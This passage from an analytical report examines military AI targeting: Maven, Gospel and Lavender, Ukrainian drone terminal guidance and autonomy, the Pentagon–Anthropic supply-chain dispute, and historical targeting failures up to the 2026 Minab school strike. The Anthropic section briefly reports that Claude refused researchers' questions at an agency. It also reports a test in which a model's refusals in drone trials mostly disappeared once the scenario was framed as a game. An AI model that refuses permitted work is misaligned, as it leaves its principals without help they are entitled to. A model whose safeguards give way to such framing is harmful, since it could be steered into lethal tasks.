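One incident partly separates the two explanations. The Intercept (2019) relayed an Amnesty International report on a strike on 12 November 2017 that killed three civilian men who had gone to irrigate their farmland. Amnesty blamed the broadened mandate. The strike came weeks before Maven's reported arrival, so the looser rules could evidently lead to civilian deaths without Maven. US Africa Command said a retired officer had described the targeting standards inaccurately, but would not give its own account of them.

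The command had another explanation for the rise in strikes, which by its own count went from 35 in 2017 to 47 in 2018. It told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*, 2019) that Somali forces had become more capable and gathered more information after raids, which helped develop targets.

Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports on a broader study of 884 air operations between 2007 and May 2025. That study also linked civilian casualties to the rules for authorising strikes and to how much civilian harm commanders could accept. It used Airwars data too, so it is not an independent check on the Somali numbers.

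Maven may itself have contributed to the increase in strikes, because its purpose was to find more targets faster. In that case, it could have raised the number of deaths even if each strike was as accurate as before. It may also have prevented some deaths that looser rules would otherwise have caused. Shabibi's conclusion that there is no evidence of reduced harm is fair, but his data cannot show that Maven increased harm. Researchers could compare strikes made with and without Maven under the same rules if the Pentagon disclosed which strikes used AI, but it rarely does.

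Shabibi also describes one case in which the software's role is clearer. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha in Syria. Most of the surveillance was directed at the compound, but Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The strike killed two men, and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. He told the American broadcaster NPR that the men were farm labourers on their way home from work.

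The American military rejected Barakat's claim and has not released the results of a second review. If his account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle but still contributed to the deaths of two civilians. A better detection score would not have helped, because the software did not establish who was in the vehicle or why they were driving past. It brought the vehicle to the commander's attention during a raid, when there was little time to find out.

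### The Gospel and Lavender

Israel's Gospel system recommends mainly buildings and other structures as targets. It compares surveillance data with patterns from earlier targets and passes its recommendations to an analyst. Aviv Kohavi, who headed the Israeli military until 2023, said that the military's target division had produced 50 targets a year in Gaza before the May 2021 war and produced 100 a day during it. Israeli forces attacked about half of the targets produced during the war.

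Other figures for the same war suggest a smaller role for the software. Israel struck about 1,500 targets, and roughly 200 of them came from the Gospel. Kohavi may have been describing the output of the whole division, which employed hundreds of people. For the war that began in October 2023, the military said it had struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December, but NPR could not establish how many the Gospel had proposed.

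A review by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, found that the Gospel's training data included examples of targets but lacked examples of things that were not targets, because analysts had discarded the intelligence they rejected. A model trained that way has little basis for distinguishing a militant's house from the house next door. The institute's vice president hoped that the military had since corrected the problem.

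Six Israeli intelligence officers told the magazines +972 and Local Call that the Lavender software listed up to 37,000 Palestinian men it had linked to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The magazines shared the testimony with The Guardian. The military approved wide use of Lavender after a sample showed 90 percent accuracy. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the men did not belong on it.

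One officer said that he spent 20 seconds on each target and added nothing but "a stamp of approval". Another defended the practice, saying that a junior militant did not justify more time and staff. The officers also said that the military often attacked low-ranking men at home with unguided bombs, which destroyed the whole house. An entire family could therefore die even when the target was correctly identified.

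The Israeli military called some of these claims baseless and said others reflected a misunderstanding of its rules and international law. It said it had no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether a person is one. It described the "system" as a database that lets analysts cross-check intelligence from several sources, and said the analysts must verify each target independently.

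In both accounts, software combined information on suspected militants and a person approved each target. The accounts differ on whether the software's output amounted to an identification and how carefully anyone checked it. Six separate witnesses make a serious case, but they are anonymous, and the military has an interest in denying their claims. Records of how long each review took and how often analysts rejected a name would settle much of the dispute.

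Lavender's task is also harder to test than most of Maven's. A tester can establish whether an object in a photograph is a tank, but whether someone belongs to an armed group depends partly on how membership is defined. A man who paid dues ten years ago or shares a phone with his brother may look like a member in the data. A stated accuracy of 90 percent therefore depends on who labeled the sample and by what standard.

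### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Armed forces that buy general language models also depend on companies that may set conditions on their use. In early 2026, the Pentagon asked for the right to use Anthropic's Claude for all lawful purposes, but the company wanted to exclude mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The talks failed, and on 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which allowed him to bar its products from military contracts.

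The Pentagon argues that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations its software may support. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, said in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The restrictions he described go well beyond the two exceptions over which the talks broke down. Claude had also already been part of Maven, which is battlefield management by any ordinary definition. The same article cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon kept using Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks failed.

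The Pentagon has a stronger argument about safety. It told the court that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) lists the evidence: Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment.

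Anthropic says that today's most advanced AI is too unreliable to control fully autonomous weapons. The Vals AI test supports that view, and Anthropic's own model marked the school most often. The test also suggests that changing suppliers may not end refusals. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cooperated in 6 percent of the drone trials, but in 92 percent after the researchers told it that the scenario was a computer game. The test used general-purpose models, and versions for the armed forces may behave differently.

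Anthropic argued in court that the designation was retaliation for its public statements on AI safety. Judge Rita Lin in California agreed in August and struck down the designation under one of the laws. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld it under the other law by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon's concern was reasonable and that the law did not require malicious intent. It also found that the failed negotiations, not Anthropic's speech, had led to the designation.

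Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they argued that the Pentagon had announced its decision before giving its reasons, and that the ruling would discourage AI companies from setting safeguards.

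Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, on the grounds that the case raises no legal questions of broad importance. Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The designation upheld in September remains in force for now.

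Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, has said that Maven now uses models from xAI and OpenAI, as well as the Nemotron model, whose parameters are public. The Pentagon had ordered the armed forces to phase out Anthropic's products within six months. Replacing a model in that time is feasible because Maven already supported several. But testers would have to repeat their work for each replacement, as they would for a retrained detection model, and do so while American forces were using Maven in a war.

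## Autonomous drones in Ukraine

Maven and the Israeli systems recommend targets to people in headquarters with working networks. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the link between a pilot and a drone seconds before impact, so the drone must finish the flight on its own. Most of these drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters that carry explosives and send video to a pilot's screen. Ukraine built about two million drones of all kinds in 2024, so the war provides far more experience with tactical autonomy than any exercise.

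### Why the drone must finish the flight

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes how Russian forces jam drones. Portable jammers block radio signals within 200 to 300 metres of a valuable vehicle, and large transmitters cover much wider areas. Hills and buildings also block the signals, and Ukraine's own jammers sometimes disable Ukrainian drones.

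A drone flying at 90 kilometres an hour takes ten seconds to cross 250 metres of jamming. In that time, a truck moving at 36 kilometres an hour travels 100 metres. The drone will miss if it merely holds its course, so it needs software that follows the truck.

This software is called terminal guidance, target lock or last-mile navigation. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test in which a pilot flew a drone made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law towards a car. He selected the car, and a red flash confirmed the lock. He then let go of the control stick, and the drone flew itself to the car. According to Bondar, one algorithm tracks the target, another controls the flight, and a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline.

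The pilot chose a specific car, so the drone was semi-autonomous by the American definition. But once jamming cuts the link, nobody can call off the attack. 24 Kanal's *Український FPV-дрон з ШІ навчився атакувати навіть після втрати зв'язку* reports that a newer drone with the same guidance module can lock onto a target up to a kilometre away. This helps against jammers with a longer range, but at 90 kilometres an hour the drone may fly for 40 seconds after the pilot last sees the target, and the attack continues even if an ambulance stops beside the target in that time.

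Terminal guidance doesn't help if a drone loses its link before the pilot has found a target. A Ukrainian manufacturer described this problem in 2024, when Russian forces were jamming along the front line rather than near the targets, according to *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), from the US-based Institute for the Study of War. The VGI-9 guidance system can hold a drone's height, speed and direction until the drone leaves the jammed area, but the pilot then needs the video back to choose a target.

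Both armies also use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries video and commands without radio. These make up 70 percent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). Vitaliy Goncharuk, a Ukrainian technology executive, says in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* that cables proved far more effective than AI targeting. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, argues in *8-inch UB60D FPV drone with autonomous terminal guidance system codified* that units are switching to autonomous guidance because cable is scarce, and because guidance is cheaper and works at longer range. He sells the guidance, but a shortage of cable would be a good reason to switch even if cable worked better.

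### How mature each function is

| Function | State of use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation without satellites | Established on long-range drones by early 2025 | Needs recognisable ground and good stored maps |
| Target lock | Common on Ukrainian FPV drones by late 2025 | Moving targets and poor cameras |
| Automatic target recognition | In use, but unreliable at the front | Camouflage, forest and false alarms |
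| Coordination of several drones | Small groups | Little public evidence of large swarms |
| Selection and attack without approval | Reported for some Russian drones and possible for some Ukrainian ones | Outsiders cannot confirm how much control people keep |

Ukrainian long-range drones must cross a strip of jamming about 60 kilometres wide along the border. Their computers compare camera images with stored satellite and terrain data, and the drones follow routes that usually have more than 1,000 waypoints. Navigation had become much more autonomous than attack when Bondar wrote. A pilot still mainly steered the final approach of the Lyutyi, the drone reportedly responsible for up to 80 percent of successful attacks on Russian refineries.

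Accounts of Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian drone raid on several Russian airfields in June 2025, disagree about the role of AI in targeting. James and Brahimi (2025) write in *How AI with ‘nurtured consciousness’ could transform warfare* that Russian jammers disabled satellite navigation and communications, after which the drones navigated autonomously and "backup AI targeting" took over. Lyuba Shipovich, who heads the Ukrainian organisation Dignitas, told Euromaidan Press that the AI mainly stabilised the drones and supported their operators, and made no decisions about targets.

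Both accounts could be partly true if the software steered drones towards aircraft that people had already chosen. James invests in companies that develop military AI, and Shipovich's organisation works closely with Ukrainian soldiers, so neither is a neutral witness. Parked aircraft are large, still and easy to see, so the raid is weak evidence of how well software finds a truck in a wood.

### Hit rates

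The best-known figures are from Bondar, who reports that terminal guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Nobody appears to have measured this in a controlled trial. Several interviewees from military organisations and companies agreed on the figures, but some of those companies sell the technology. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that guided drones were three or four times as likely to hit, but it relied on Bondar.

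TFL-1, The Fourth Law's module, has performed worse in combat than in tests. RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde, reports that the first ten test launches all hit their targets. A pilot in the Nemesis brigade then said that about half of its first 20 strikes had succeeded.

| Who gave the figure | Without guidance | With guidance | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bondar's interviewees | 10–20% | 70–80% | Shared estimate |
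| Front-line operators interviewed by CSIS | 10–15% for most missions, 30–50% for highly skilled pilots | Not given | Their own experience |
| A unit testing TFL-1 | Not given | 10 out of 10 | Test launches |
| A Nemesis pilot | Not given | About 10 out of 20 | First combat launches |
| Makers of drones with TFL-1 | Not given | 2 to 4 times better | Their own estimates, with no published method |

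If the launches were independent, ten hits in 20 would be consistent with a true hit rate of about 27 to 73 percent. The true rate is probably higher than is usual without guidance, but it may be no higher than a highly skilled pilot achieves by hand. The module may therefore help beginners most. Bondar reports that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in a day or less, which matters to an army short of trained pilots.

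The rates may also count different things. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, 60 get close enough to lock onto a target, and 45 hit. The hit rate is 75 percent if it counts only the drones that locked on, but 45 percent if it counts every launch. "Hit" can also cover different outcomes. Bondar notes that a guided drone will probably strike a tank somewhere, though not necessarily where the armour is thin, and one hit may disable the tank without destroying it.

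The TFL-1 guidance module costs $50 to $100, at most a tenth of the price of a typical FPV drone, according to Інше ТВ's *Українські FPV-дрони отримали ШІ-наведення* (2025). At that price, even a small increase in the hit rate can make it worth buying. If the module adds 10 percent to the price of a drone, for example, the cost per hit stays the same when the hit rate rises from 15 percent to 16.5 percent. A unit could measure the gain by fitting modules to a randomly chosen half of its drones and comparing hit rates across all launches.

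Cheap modules still failed commercially at first. Viktor Sakharchuk, who heads the Ukrainian developer Twist Robotics, told Euromaidan Press that large-scale use began in March 2024 but interest had collapsed by June. He said one company had sold cheap kits without training, and soldiers who configured them badly concluded that guidance didn't work. His company competes in the same market, but others in the industry also say that early products performed poorly.

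Russia had similar trouble. Its Lancet-3 loitering munition gained a target-lock feature in 2023, but footage published in January 2024 showed one locking onto an armoured vehicle, then turning away at the last moment and hitting a pile of debris. ISW reports that Russia began serial production of another drone with target lock, the Tyuvik, in May 2025. Its developers say that an operator picks the target and the drone can then strike without a link to the operator. ISW gives no hit rate for either weapon.

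### Finding a target without a pilot

Target lock needs a person to find the target first, a step that automatic recognition removes. ZIR System, a Ukrainian company, told CSIS that its module detects vehicles and infantry and locks onto them from a kilometre away. Bondar lists countering decoys and camouflage among the benefits of AI, but she also reports that the Ukrainian systems in use were limited to basic recognition and tracking.

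Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, is less optimistic. In a March 2026 Military Times article carried by Air Force Times, he said that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are camouflaged. His estimate also lacks a published test, but he develops such drones and gains nothing by understating their abilities.

Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit, told Euromaidan Press that trees confuse drones' software and that it can mistake shiny puddles for vehicles. An engineer quoted by Інше ТВ said that drones need better cameras to recognise people reliably. A developer cited by ISW said in May 2025 that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres, half the distance ZIR System claims. The two companies may use different cameras or be describing different conditions.

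If software finds 45 percent of targets and hits 75 percent of those, it hits about a third of all the targets present. A drone that locks on very reliably can therefore still fail to detect most of the targets an attentive pilot would find. Matviyuk expects automatic targeting to work much better in large offensives, when vehicles are in the open. Trucks on a supply road are also hard to hide, which may explain why Ukraine has given more autonomy to drones that attack Russian logistics.

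### Groups of drones and attacks without approval

*Teslova (2026), in Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, relays a BBC report on one of these drones, the Hornet. Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence intelligence firm Janes, said that Ukraine can launch hundreds of them towards a rough area more than 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto Russian military targets as they find them. A Hornet used this way is an autonomous weapon under the American definition if nobody approves the individual targets. It is unclear from Brown's description whether that is the case, since an operator with a working link could still approve each attack.

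Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said it left the final strike decision to an operator. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expects operators to remain necessary, because a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own could develop an error on the way and threaten friendly troops or civilians.

The most explicit report of attacks without an operator's approval concerns a Russian drone that reportedly navigated by terrain and selected its own targets. In May 2025 a Ukrainian electronic warfare expert observed six of these drones with wings of different colours, apparently so that they could recognise one another. ISW reports that Russia was launching 30 to 50 a day, in test groups of two to six. Інше ТВ mentions a Russian model called V2U with a range of up to 100 kilometres, which may be the same drone.

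This account comes mainly from Ukraine, Russia's enemy. Examining a captured drone can reveal a powerful computer and a camera, but it may not show whether the crew had orders to approve each target. Euromaidan Press adds that the drones carried 4G modems, through which a person might have watched or intervened. The account deserves serious attention, but it does not prove that people had given up control.

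Coordination within groups of drones is limited on both sides. By the second half of 2025, Ukrainian forces had flown more than a hundred missions with software from the company Swarmer, which lets a group decide which drone strikes first and adapt if one fails. Deciding the order of attack is a form of cooperation, but it is much easier than dividing a large area among hundreds of drones that cannot communicate because of jamming. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked near Kharkiv with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but people controlled all the machines remotely.

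### Microphones, radar and telephones

Ukraine also uses multimodal fusion to find incoming drones and missiles. Radar is less effective against low-flying ones, so a network called Zvook detects them by sound. Each station costs about $500 and uses a curved dish to concentrate sound on a microphone. A neural network distinguishes the noise of a drone's engine from the sounds of cars, birds and people. Bondar reports that the stations can detect drones up to 4.8 kilometres away and cruise missiles up to 6.9.

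The latest stations also measure the direction of a sound. One station cannot measure the distance to a drone, but two can locate it where their directions cross. Because the stations emit no signal that Russian forces could detect, Ukraine can leave many radars off to hide them from attack and turn them on when the microphones detect a sound.

Sound, however, takes about 14 seconds to travel 4.8 kilometres, and a detection typically appears in Delta, Ukraine's battle management system, within another 12 seconds. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour could cover 1.3 kilometres in that time, so the fusion software has to correct for both delays before it compares the sound with a radar track.

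Bondar gives Zvook's false positive rate as 1.6 percent. This could mean that 1.6 percent of its alerts are false, which would be excellent, or that the network mistakes 1.6 percent of harmless sounds for threats. In the second case, a station that hears 500 harmless vehicles a day would raise eight false alerts.

Civilians add reports through an app called ePPO. A user with a verified identity selects "drone", "missile" or another type and presses a red button. The report reaches air defence officers within two to seven seconds. Software combines the reports to estimate the object's path and warns people further along it. These warnings could create a feedback loop if a user who has just received one mistakes the sound of a motorcycle for a drone and reports it. The software would then count a report caused by its own prediction as new evidence, unless it discounts reports that follow a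 warning.

Delta combines drone video, satellite images, sensor data and text on one map. A program called Griselda extracts locations from soldiers' chat messages and intercepted Russian calls. Its founder estimates that it cuts the human labour involved by 99 percent. Five chat messages about a tank may all repeat one sighting, but drone operators can then send a drone to the reported position and record new evidence.

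It is difficult to say how much this fusion improves air defence. Ukraine's General Staff, cited in UA.News' *Ukraine's Air Defense Forces Shoot Down 60–80% of Russian Jet Drones*, says its forces shot down nearly 60 percent of Russia's jet-powered Geran-4 drones over three months. The 80 percent in the headline comes from individual attacks. Both figures are affected by fog and a shortage of missiles, so they measure the whole defence rather than the sensors alone. DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) reported that skilled pilots were still flying Ukraine's interceptor drones by hand, so automatic detection did not yet lead to automatic interception.

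### Combat data and retraining

Ukraine's defence ministry learned early that a change in the fighting can make a model obsolete. In 2022 a team called Avengers trained models on footage from roadside cameras to track Russian columns. After Russian forces withdrew from the north, few columns used those roads, so the team had to start again with drone footage, which showed vehicles at a smaller size and from different angles.

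The team now runs a regular cycle. Drones record the front, people label the footage to a common standard, and companies train small models for particular cameras, heights or targets. Units then use the updated models. When the enemy changes its camouflage or tactics, new footage shows the change. The cycle can be fast. Zvook's engineers need about a week to collect enough sound to train a model on a new type of drone, and they then update all the stations remotely.

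*Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the Avengers collection held more than 5 million labelled frames by September 2026, mostly from Delta. British companies may now train models on the data but may not download it. The ministry anonymises the footage and delays its release to protect soldiers. Models trained on the delayed footage may fail against new camouflage.

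A second platform, Brave1 Dataroom, opened in January 2026. Interfax-Ukraine's *Brave1 спільно з Palantir запускають платформу Dataroom* reports that Ukraine's state defence technology agency built it with Palantir and the armed forces, initially to help companies detect and intercept enemy drones. It holds ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets in different weather and at different times of day. More than 100 Ukrainian companies had access by June, according to *Development of interceptor drones*. That figure measures interest in the platform, and no published results compare interceptors before and after training on it.

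The Avengers team tests models on images not used in training, including images of tanks under nets and in bushes, which should expose a model that has only memorised its training footage. But if the people labelling footage miss a well-hidden tank, they will label the scene as empty woodland, and a model may learn to treat such tanks as trees. Engineers could correct some of these labels by reviewing old footage once a hidden tank has moved or fired.

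According to ISW, Russia had no equivalent of Delta in mid-2025 but was trying to build one. ISW thought central control might slow Russian developers, while Ukrainian developers lacked money, computing power and experienced staff. Russia could still copy some Ukrainian methods, though Ukrainian companies encrypt their software to make this harder.

### Missing failures and missing civilians

Armies and manufacturers seldom publish footage of failed attacks. A drone that loses its link and crashes in a field may leave no video, so even footage collected honestly will overrepresent successes. Soldiers' complaints help correct this, but they are also anecdotes, and a pilot who had three bad flights may have been using a faulty camera.

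The figures also go out of date quickly. In June 2025, ISW wrote that neither side was using AI drones at scale. By October, DroneXL described last-mile targeting as fairly standard across Ukraine's FPV fleet. Use probably did increase, but ISW also applied a stricter standard, under which a drone that cannot choose its own target is not fully AI-enabled. Max Makarchuk, who leads AI work at Brave1, said in 2025 that the share of drones hitting their targets was constantly falling, so Bondar's figures from early that year may no longer be accurate for either guided or unguided drones.

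The front also has few civilians, which makes recognition errors look less serious there than elsewhere. Suppose 95 of every 100 vans near the front are military. A drone that attacks any van will be wrong five times in 100. In a city where only two vans in 100 are military, the same drone would be wrong 98 times. Ukraine now uses Hornet drones to hunt supply vehicles on roads far behind the front, where civilian traffic is likely to be heavier, so a hit rate measured at the front is a poor guide to how many civilians the drones might endanger.

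## Investigated failures from 1979 to 2026

Armies seldom publish footage of failed drone attacks, but official inquiries, declassified records and leaks describe some other military errors in detail.

### False missile warnings in 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at American command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. The US General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined the alarm in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for such attacks, had accidentally fed data from a test scenario into its live warning computers, and nothing on the screens marked the missiles as simulated.

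Fighters took off, and so did the president's command aircraft for nuclear war, without the president aboard. Officers meanwhile checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no attack, and the alert ended within minutes. The check worked because the stations' readings had not passed through the computers that held the test data.

NORAD built a separate centre for testing, but a different fault occurred seven months later. On 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles launched from submarines and then, seconds later, about 200. Bomber crews started their engines. Screens at other command posts showed different figures, and again the sensors had detected no attack.

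Engineers traced the fault to a 46-cent computer chip. NORAD constantly sent filler messages to check that its lines worked. These messages had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s. The computer scientist Alan Borning points out in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987) that the messages lacked the standard codes for detecting such errors. Even a very simple code, such as the sum of the digits, would have helped, because a receiver that got "200" with a sum of 0 would have rejected the message.

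### The Soviet alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system called Oko reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Its satellites looked for the hot exhaust of a rising missile against the darkness of space. Sunlight reflected from high clouds apparently produced a similar signal.

The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm. He later said that he did not expect the United States to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and that he distrusted the new system. Ground radars never confirmed the launches, but they could not have detected missiles until several minutes into the flight. Petrov therefore relied mainly on his judgement that such an attack was improbable, and he said afterwards that he had been far from certain.

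The evidence is weaker than for the American alarms, because the Soviet Union published no inquiry. The story comes largely from Petrov's interviews and the recollections of his former commander, Yury Votintsev. It is also unclear what would have happened if Petrov had reported the warning as genuine, since his superiors would still have had to decide whether to believe it.

### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Navy investigators led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty could compare the crew's memories with recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system.

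Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. Aegis tracked the airliner correctly. To identify it, an operator read the code from its transponder, a device that answers radar signals. He picked up a civilian code but also a military one that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He assigned the military code to the airliner's track, but it probably came from an aircraft on the ground, because he had left his equipment set to read signals from the area around the airport.

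Crew members then reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although the recordings show it climbing. Fogarty's team attributed this to stress and "scenario fulfillment", the tendency to fit evidence to an expected attack. Most of the ship's radio warnings went out on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive, and a sailor who looked for the flight in a timetable missed it because it had left 27 minutes late. The captain fired about seven minutes after the airliner took off.

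Fogarty's report concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on Aegis data. This is close to the opposite of automation bias, since the crew trusted their own false reports over correct data. But the system's design contributed, because the large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude, and he depended on what people told him.

### Patriot in 2003

The Patriot air defence system classifies objects partly by their speed, height and path. In automatic mode, it can fire unless its crew stops it. On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Tornado did not answer the battery's identification signal, probably because its transponder had lost power. The crew had about a minute to decide. They believed a missile was coming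 at them and fired, killing both airmen.

A British board of inquiry found that the software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have used. The battery was also still waiting for some of its communications equipment, which made it harder to consult units with a wider view of the airspace.

On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the computer had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of interference between radars. A commander ordered the launchers made ready as a precaution. The system was in automatic mode, so this order was enough to make it fire. A person was on the loop, supervising the system, but did not realise that the order would make it fire.

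In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published a review recommending that Patriot operators have more control over the system's major actions. The board also noted that coalition aircraft had flown 41,000 sorties while Patriot had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Real targets were rare, as in the satellite search for launchers, and friendly flights were so numerous that even a very small error rate could be expected to kill friendly crews.

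### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The wider attack had begun at 9.45 that morning. The provincial governor said the school was hit an hour later, according to *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026).

The most detailed public account of the cause is a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times republished in September as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry told Bloomberg that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school building and its grounds. They described an accumulation of small errors, several of which someone could have caught.

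The error began with an outdated record of the site. The school stood on land that had been part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show a single compound in 2013 and, by 2016, a fence between the base and the school, which had its own entrance. By 2018 the school had brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. It also had a website, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. American intelligence still classified the building as a Guard facility. The Office of Senator Tim Kaine's *Letter to SecDef on Minab strikes* (2026) attributes the outdated information to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which is responsible for the military's main target database.

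An earlier Bloomberg report, carried in June by the Los Angeles Times as *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), describes how an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and wrote a remark in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the official database, MIDB, so the remark never reached commanders. Other staff reviewed the same building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the database.

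MIDB dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual entry. It holds both the target and no-strike lists, so one uncorrected entry can put a building on the wrong list and keep it off the right one. The Pentagon is replacing MIDB with a more automated database called MARS, but the replacement is years behind schedule.

Before the war, analysts tried to update thousands of records. Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets*, which summarises a CNN report from July, reports that the analysts began with mobile targets and sites that threatened American forces. Fixed sites had lower priority, so the record for the Guard base next to the school was more than ten years old when the war began. Satellite images from December 2025 showed dozens of children in the schoolyard.

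The databases contained warnings that some records were out of date and needed checking. Senior commanders bypassed these warnings and approved the strikes, according to Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Two of his sources said the commanders did this for "expediency" and that it directly contributed to the strike on the school.

A review by specialists in preventing civilian harm might also have caught the error, because their work included mapping nearby civilian buildings. Hegseth had cut Central Command's team of these specialists from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team looked at the site. Bloomberg's sources said commanders had also chosen not to involve the specialists in planning.

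### How many people died

Published death tolls still differ months after the strike. Cohen reports the figure from Iranian state media. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) gives the count Minab's prosecutor announced in April, and *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* (Straight Arrow News) cites Amnesty's count. Airwars (2026) updated its assessment in October.

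| Source of the count | People killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media | At least 182 | 168 |
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Amnesty International | 156 | 120 |
| Airwars | At least 157 | "The vast majority" |
| Bloomberg, September | More than 150 | At least 123 |

The prosecutor's count, the most detailed, lists 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. By this count, most of the children who died were boys, although many news reports describe a girls' school. Early reports gave higher totals, such as at least 165 in Michigan Public (2026). A total of just over 150 now seems most likely because the later counts roughly agree, although they may draw on some of the same Iranian records.

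### What the public record establishes

Satellite images that anyone can check show that the school had been separate from the base for about a decade, and photos and videos show that at least one Tomahawk hit the cluster of buildings. The rest of the account depends mainly on anonymous officials. Several news organisations have reported that outdated information led to the strike, but they may share some sources.

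The United States had still not publicly accepted responsibility when Bloomberg published its September investigation. President Trump first suggested that Iran was to blame. In July he said there could be no conclusive report, but acknowledged that old intelligence might be the cause. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that the school sat on an active cruise missile site, according to The Yeshiva World's *CENTCOM Chief*. Dawn reported that Iran's foreign ministry called this a fabrication. Even if missiles were nearby, that would not explain why the American record classified the school itself as a military building.

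The Pentagon had not published its investigation report by mid-October. An Air Force general from outside Central Command led the inquiry and submitted his findings in April. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, another Bloomberg story, says that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. Bills in both houses of Congress would require its release.

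Central Command also did not order the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which DIA analysts review all the intelligence on a strike. An American official told Cohen that the independent inquiry replaced it. Cohen's other sources said the two could have run at the same time, and that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned. If so, commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran could not learn from the mistake.

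A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. It found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that the failure "went beyond negligence".

### Whether AI contributed

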